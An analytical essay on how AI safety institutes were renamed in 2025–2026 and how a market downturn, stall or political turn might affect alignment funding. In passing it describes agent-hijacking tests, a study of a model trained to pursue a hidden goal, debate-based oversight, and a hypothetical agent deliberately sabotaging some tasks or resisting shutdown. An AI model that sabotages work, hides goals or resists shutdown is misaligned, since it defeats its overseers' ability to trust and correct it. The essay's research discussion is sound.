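Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". But the release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

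That was narrower than the original remit. When the previous government founded the institute in November 2023, it listed risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so it may never have done much work on the subject it gave up.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programs. He also wrote that the risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the new name could still cover alignment research.

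The institute expanded this work after the name change. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, and the AI Security Institute still lists pre-release testing of leading models among its main activities. AI Now, a research institute in New York, objected to the security institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it took as a sign of a turn toward military uses. Kyle did want closer work with defense and the police, but the institute kept its existing sponsor and gained new partners. The government's register of organizations lists the old institute as closed and gives the reason as "changed_name", which is roughly accurate.

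The word "security" may have helped protect the budget under a government that wanted growth and had little money to spare. To show this, we would need to know what the Treasury would have offered an institute for AI safety.

### The United States: a bigger change of remit

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The institute dated from the Biden administration, and all three goals in its 2024 strategy contained the phrase "AI safety". The list of CAISI's tasks in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) does not contain the word "safety".

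The center would keep much of its practical work, including making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included looking for hidden malicious behavior in foreign models and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

People disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), a researcher at Harvard, thought the government was moving from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and competition. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. He was writing for a group that lobbies for the center's funding, so he had a reason to stress continuity.

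The center's publications support both. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the renamed center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported shortcomings and security risks. One of its tests measured how easily hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent, a problem the old institute had been working on that January. The center had kept some of its methods and applied them to a foreign competitor, as its new remit required.

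The center then stopped publishing its evaluations. On June 30, 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd asked it to resume in a letter that cited the DeepSeek evaluation (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It had not done so by November, when the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

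A change in who was in charge fits the dates of this silence better than the new name does, because the center had published the DeepSeek evaluation under that name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center in about April 2026. Budd addressed his letter to those two men. The dates don't prove that either of them ordered the center to stop, and losing two directors in a few months could also have delayed its reports.

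### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Agencies therefore had to start using the term before they knew what it covered.

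The US government's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" is close to pure renaming. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its existing programs and contracts were to continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The State Department told staff to use the new term in emails, speeches and job titles but to leave legal language and historical records alone (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026). In December some agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

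Trump said he preferred the new term because it was more accurate. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". By that account, the government was worried about public opinion, as researchers were in the 1980s when they chose modest names such as "knowledge-based systems" to lower expectations. But Trump chose a name that promises more than "artificial intelligence" does, at a time when investors were eager to believe it.

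## What would a downturn do to alignment research?

The effect would depend on whether share prices, AI progress or political support fell first. If AI shares lost half their value, donors might give about 30 percent less than they now plan, by the rough estimate below, but still more than twice what they gave in 2025. A stall in AI progress would weaken the case for some alignment research and reduce its funding. A political turn against safety would reduce funding less, but it could end outside researchers' access to unreleased models. Renaming the work would probably help mainly if political support fell.

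### Three kinds of downturn

In a financial fall, AI shares lose much of their value while the models keep improving. In a stall, the models stop improving much. In a political turn, governments drop or oppose safety work, regardless of technical progress.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations, research funding disappears and companies shut down their pilot projects. He thinks the expert systems boom ended this way. In realism, the boom fades slowly while people work out what the technology can do and build it into larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did after some "growing pains".

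Technology shares crashed in 2000 while internet use kept growing, so a financial crash can come in the middle of an explosion. A stall would lead to disillusionment or, if investors took it calmly, to realism. None of Senator's endings is a political turn, but he warns that if companies raced to deploy AI carelessly and caused a disaster, governments would regulate heavily and research funding would disappear. That would be a turn against AI rather than against safety, and alignment researchers might gain funding while other AI researchers lost it.

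### How 2026 differs from 1987

AI is a far bigger business than it was in 1987. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Symbolics and its rivals built Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is one of the most valuable companies in the world. More than a billion people use AI, and The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. Customers are unlikely to abandon AI the way they abandoned Lisp machines, though they could switch to cheaper models.

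A fall would be more dangerous now than it was then because of how companies are paying for the boom. Five technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, by Bloomberg's count, and they are borrowing for part of it. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England puts these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes leases and guarantees as well as debt, and is not a forecast of losses, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

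The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. A donor who owned shares in both companies would be less diversified than they appeared.

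### Has a financial fall already begun?

Chip shares have already had a severe downturn. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reported that Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value between October 6 and November 20, while the Nasdaq lost 17.9 percent. He blamed declining confidence in AI spending, tighter credit and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia had just reported strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast.

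Politics contributed too. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an earlier drop after midterm voters backed limits on data centers.

By December 1, Nvidia's stock had recovered to about 34 percent below its record, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Three days later, it was down another 8.1 percent with an hour of trading left. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked the fall to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the investment. Those doubts had grown after a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets.

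Anthropic's shares, meanwhile, closed at $88.91 on November 20, just above their offering price of $83, and Fortune put them about 45 percent above that price by December 4. Donors with Anthropic shares have therefore fared very differently this autumn from donors with Nvidia shares. Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI policy written after the release of GPT-5, explains that people can invest only in particular companies, not in AI progress itself, and that some of these bets conflict. If model developers keep most of the revenue, for example, companies that build products on their models will earn less. Leicht expects some of these investments to fail even if AI succeeds.

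Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of something worse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10 percent and that their own would have been higher.

### If AI shares halved

The previous section's funding figures can show roughly what a fall would do. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

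1. AI shares lose half their value and stay there for a year. Everything else the donors own keeps its value.
2. Each funder gives away the same fraction of its wealth as before.
3. Without the fall, each funder would have given the amount that Manifund expected for 2026.
4. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is entirely in AI shares. The percentages for the other funders are guesses, because complete figures are not public. Coefficient Giving's is fairly high because its main donors have held shares in Meta and Anthropic, and Astralis's is low because it refuses donations from major AI companies and their staff.

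A funder with 60 percent of its wealth in AI shares would lose half of that 60 percent, so its giving would fall by 30 percent. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Planned | Assumed share of wealth in AI | After the fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 60% | 700 | −300 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 100% | 125 | −125 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 50% | 150 | −50 |
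| Macroscopic | 100 | 50% | 75 | −25 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 20% | 90 | −10 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 70% | 42 | −22 |
| Seven smaller funders | 138 | 50% | 103 | −35 |
| Total | 1,852 | | 1,285 | −567 |

In a downturn, donors would give 31 percent less. The loss would be about equal to their total giving in 2025, but they would still give more than twice that total.

The first assumption is probably too optimistic, because a fall this large would also lower the value of other investments. If the donors' other assets lost 20 percent, the total would be about $1,141 million, or 38 percent less than planned.

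The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. A foundation can spend a larger fraction of its wealth in a bad year, but Open Philanthropy paused most new AI commitments after its donors' losses in 2022. New applicants would suffer most, because funders would try to keep their existing promises. If $600 million of the planned money were already promised, the amount left for new grants would fall 45 percent, from $1,252 million to $685 million.

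The government institutes' tax-funded budgets would not change at first, though a recession might reduce them later.

In a downturn, a company's spending would depend on how much it relies on investors. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year, earns $10 billion and raises the rest. If investors halved their contribution, the company would have to cut its spending to $15 billion. If it cut every team equally, an alignment team that cost $100 million would then get $75 million.

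Future giving is more exposed to a downturn than present giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is therefore becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

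Even so, the sums would be large after a fall. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, which would make the pledge worth about $87 billion. If the shares lost half their value, the pledge would still be worth more than 20 times what donors plan to give AI safety in 2026, though much of it may go to other causes and the giving could take many years.

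### Would companies cut safety teams first?

A company short of money has a reason to protect the teams that bring in revenue. In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven.

Microsoft's layoffs are only partial evidence about alignment teams. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set its rules, and the people it laid off had mostly helped product designers apply them. It was also investing heavily in OpenAI at the time. OpenAI dissolved its own superalignment team during a boom, so a company's priorities may matter more than its finances.

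Companies also have a commercial reason to keep some alignment researchers, because a business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions. My best guess, which would be hard to test, is that companies would keep people who make current products more obedient and cut those who study the risks of future models.

A downturn could also make research cheaper. AI companies pay partly in shares, so a fall in share prices would reduce what they offer, and nonprofits could compete for staff more easily. Data centers with unused chips might rent them out for less. But donors would also have less to spend. In the example above, the field could employ as many people as planned only if the annual cost of a researcher, including computing, fell from $500,000 to about $347,000. Leicht thinks many people at the leading companies are there because they believe in the mission,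 in which case lower pay wouldn't persuade them to leave.

Senator noticed that articles from the 1980s treated AI scientists as scarce and free to choose among many sponsors, and he thinks this attitude probably discouraged future sponsors. His warning applies to alignment researchers, who are in a similar position while Coefficient lacks staff more than money.

### Would slower progress buy time?

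If a crash slowed AI progress, researchers would have longer to make powerful systems safe. One person who replied to Chen suggested that losing funding might therefore be acceptable, because the money would matter less if AI had slowed down.

This argument is weakest on timing. Leicht thinks AI companies have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing, and that a crash would not stop progress toward advanced AI. A comment on an essay by Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, similarly says that spending cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. Donors, however, can cut grants within months. If alignment funding fell after six months and AI progress slowed only after 24, alignment researchers would work with less money for a year and a half before the slowdown gave them any extra time.

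Another commenter on Todd's essay disagrees and expects a crash to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. This could be right, since training the best models requires far more capital than running a website did. The argument that a downturn would help alignment research by slowing AI progress therefore depends on how much of their planned spending companies could cancel. Contracts for chips and power would be better evidence of this than share prices.

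### A stall

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that AI progress is nearing its limits. It claims that another large increase in the computing power used for one kind of training would take an implausible amount of the world's electricity, and cites Ilya Sutskever's view that the age of progress through scale is over. So far, the events of 2026 are strong evidence against a stall. The Bank of England reports that the most advanced AI has kept improving since July, notably in the sophistication of agents and of models whose weights anyone can download.

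A fall in share prices would be poor evidence that AI progress had stalled. In *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, one participant trusts direct evidence about what models can do more than the market. They add that anyone who expects slower progress after a crash should have expected faster progress when shares were soaring.

If progress stalled, research on how to supervise systems more capable than people would lose its main justification. But current models would still need alignment work. The Bank of England mentions recent incidents that show how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and it treats them as a growing risk to the financial system.

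Senator expects an AI technique to end up as one component of ordinary software, as the rules of expert systems did. By analogy, some alignment methods could survive a stall as security or reliability features. A bank might buy a monitor that stops an agent from sending money to the wrong account, even if it had no interest in the research behind it. Alignment research that companies would not buy may be less likely to survive. The software industry kept the rules of expert systems but had much less use for the research on explaining them.

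### A political turn

Leicht worries mainly that a crash could damage the credibility of safety policy advocates, who have often won attention by predicting that AI would advance faster than officials expected. If a crash made those predictions look foolish, officials might dismiss the advocates' warnings too, even if the technology was still advancing. He recommends that anyone whose reputation depended on bold forecasts keep quiet for a while after a crash.

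Others see an opportunity in a downturn. Remmelt (2025) argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that AI companies would be easier to restrict after a crash because they would be distracted and unpopular. Seth Herd objected in a comment that the post didn't explain how anyone would restrict them. Leicht's essay suggests another problem, that populist campaigns against AI might displace careful safety policy.

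American politics shifted in favor of safety in the fall of 2026, while AI shares were dropping. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the AI industry's main campaign group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that groups favoring safety had become a major source of campaign money. President Trump's AI task force had also commissioned a report on risks that included the control of models. These developments count against Leicht's fear, though the market had been falling for only a few weeks before the election. Recent incidents also give safety advocates evidence that doesn't depend on a forecast.

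A future government could still turn against the work. The direct financial loss would be small, since donors plan to give far more than the British and American institutes receive. Losing access to unreleased models would be worse, because a donor can't easily replace a government's influence over AI companies.

Renaming could help if politicians objected to "AI safety" but officials still valued the research, as it did when American climate researchers avoided the words "climate change". A proposal on "agent reliability" might then be approved. In a financial fall, a donor would have less money for the work whatever it was called. If progress stalled, a new name would not make a method useful, though it might help a company sell a useful product that customers associated with a failed boom.

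### Legal duties

Companies also pay for safety work because the law requires it, and these duties would continue if share prices fell. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

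These laws guarantee some demand but not much alignment research, because a company can evaluate a model and publish a plan with a fairly small team. California's requirement to publish a plan covers only companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a developer whose revenue fell below that would be exempt.

Other duties are law but do not apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, Transformer counted three major proposals before Congress on December 4, each of which would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. None is law, so a research group would be unwise to rely on the business these proposals might create.

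### Which lines of work have another buyer?

The history of speech recognition and program verification suggests three questions about each line of alignment research: would anyone else fund it, can it show measurable progress, and what would a new sponsor leave out? The answers below are inferences from how past sponsors behaved and from who might want the work now.

| Line of work | Other likely buyers | Measured progress | What a new sponsor might drop |
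|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | AI companies fixing faults, DARPA | Partly | Questions with no immediate use |
| Evaluations | Governments, insurers, business customers | Yes | Risks that no customer faces yet |
| Verification | Chip makers, security agencies, software companies | Yes | Defining what people want from an AI |
| Oversight of stronger models | AI companies training models on hard tasks | Yes, where the answer is known | Rare, deliberate deception |
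| Theory | Universities | Theorems, but not their relevance | Most of the connection to alignment |

Interpretability would be easier to defend if it had a test like the ones DARPA used for speech. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But searching the training data also helped, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. A sponsor would want the contest repeated with and without each tool.

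Evaluations probably have the most potential buyers, because anyone who relies on a model has a reason to test it. They could also change the most under a new sponsor. After its remit changed, the American center used some of its existing methods to test a Chinese competitor's models. An insurer would presumably pay for tests of the accidents it covers, such as an agent deleting a client's records, but not for tests of whether a future model would resist being shut down.

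Verification is the alignment work most likely to keep its funding in a downturn, because chip makers were paying for it long before anyone called it alignment research. But they already know what their products should do, so they would have little reason to fund research on the harder problem of specifying how an AI assistant should behave.

Research on overseeing stronger models aims to let people, or weaker models, check work they could not do themselves. One method is debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that only the models could read. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without a debate. AI companies have a commercial use for such methods because they need to grade difficult work to train models on it.

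A commercial sponsor might still neglect the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 programming tasks, makes ordinary mistakes in 200 and deliberately sabotages five. A method that catches all the ordinary mistakes improves the share of good work by 2 percentage points, while one that catches all the sabotage improves it by 0.05 points. A company that paid for average quality would choose the first method, much as speech recognition groups had little reason to stop their systems from dropping the word "not".

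Theory, such as mathematical work on how an ideal agent would treat an instruction to shut down, has the fewest buyers. But ten theorists at $300,000 each would cost only $3 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what donors would still give after the fall in the example. One patient funder could keep a group like that going, as a Canadian institute did for neural networks. However, neural network researchers could eventually prove the skeptics wrong on shared tests, and nobody has devised an equivalent test for whether a theorem about ideal agents will help control a real agent.
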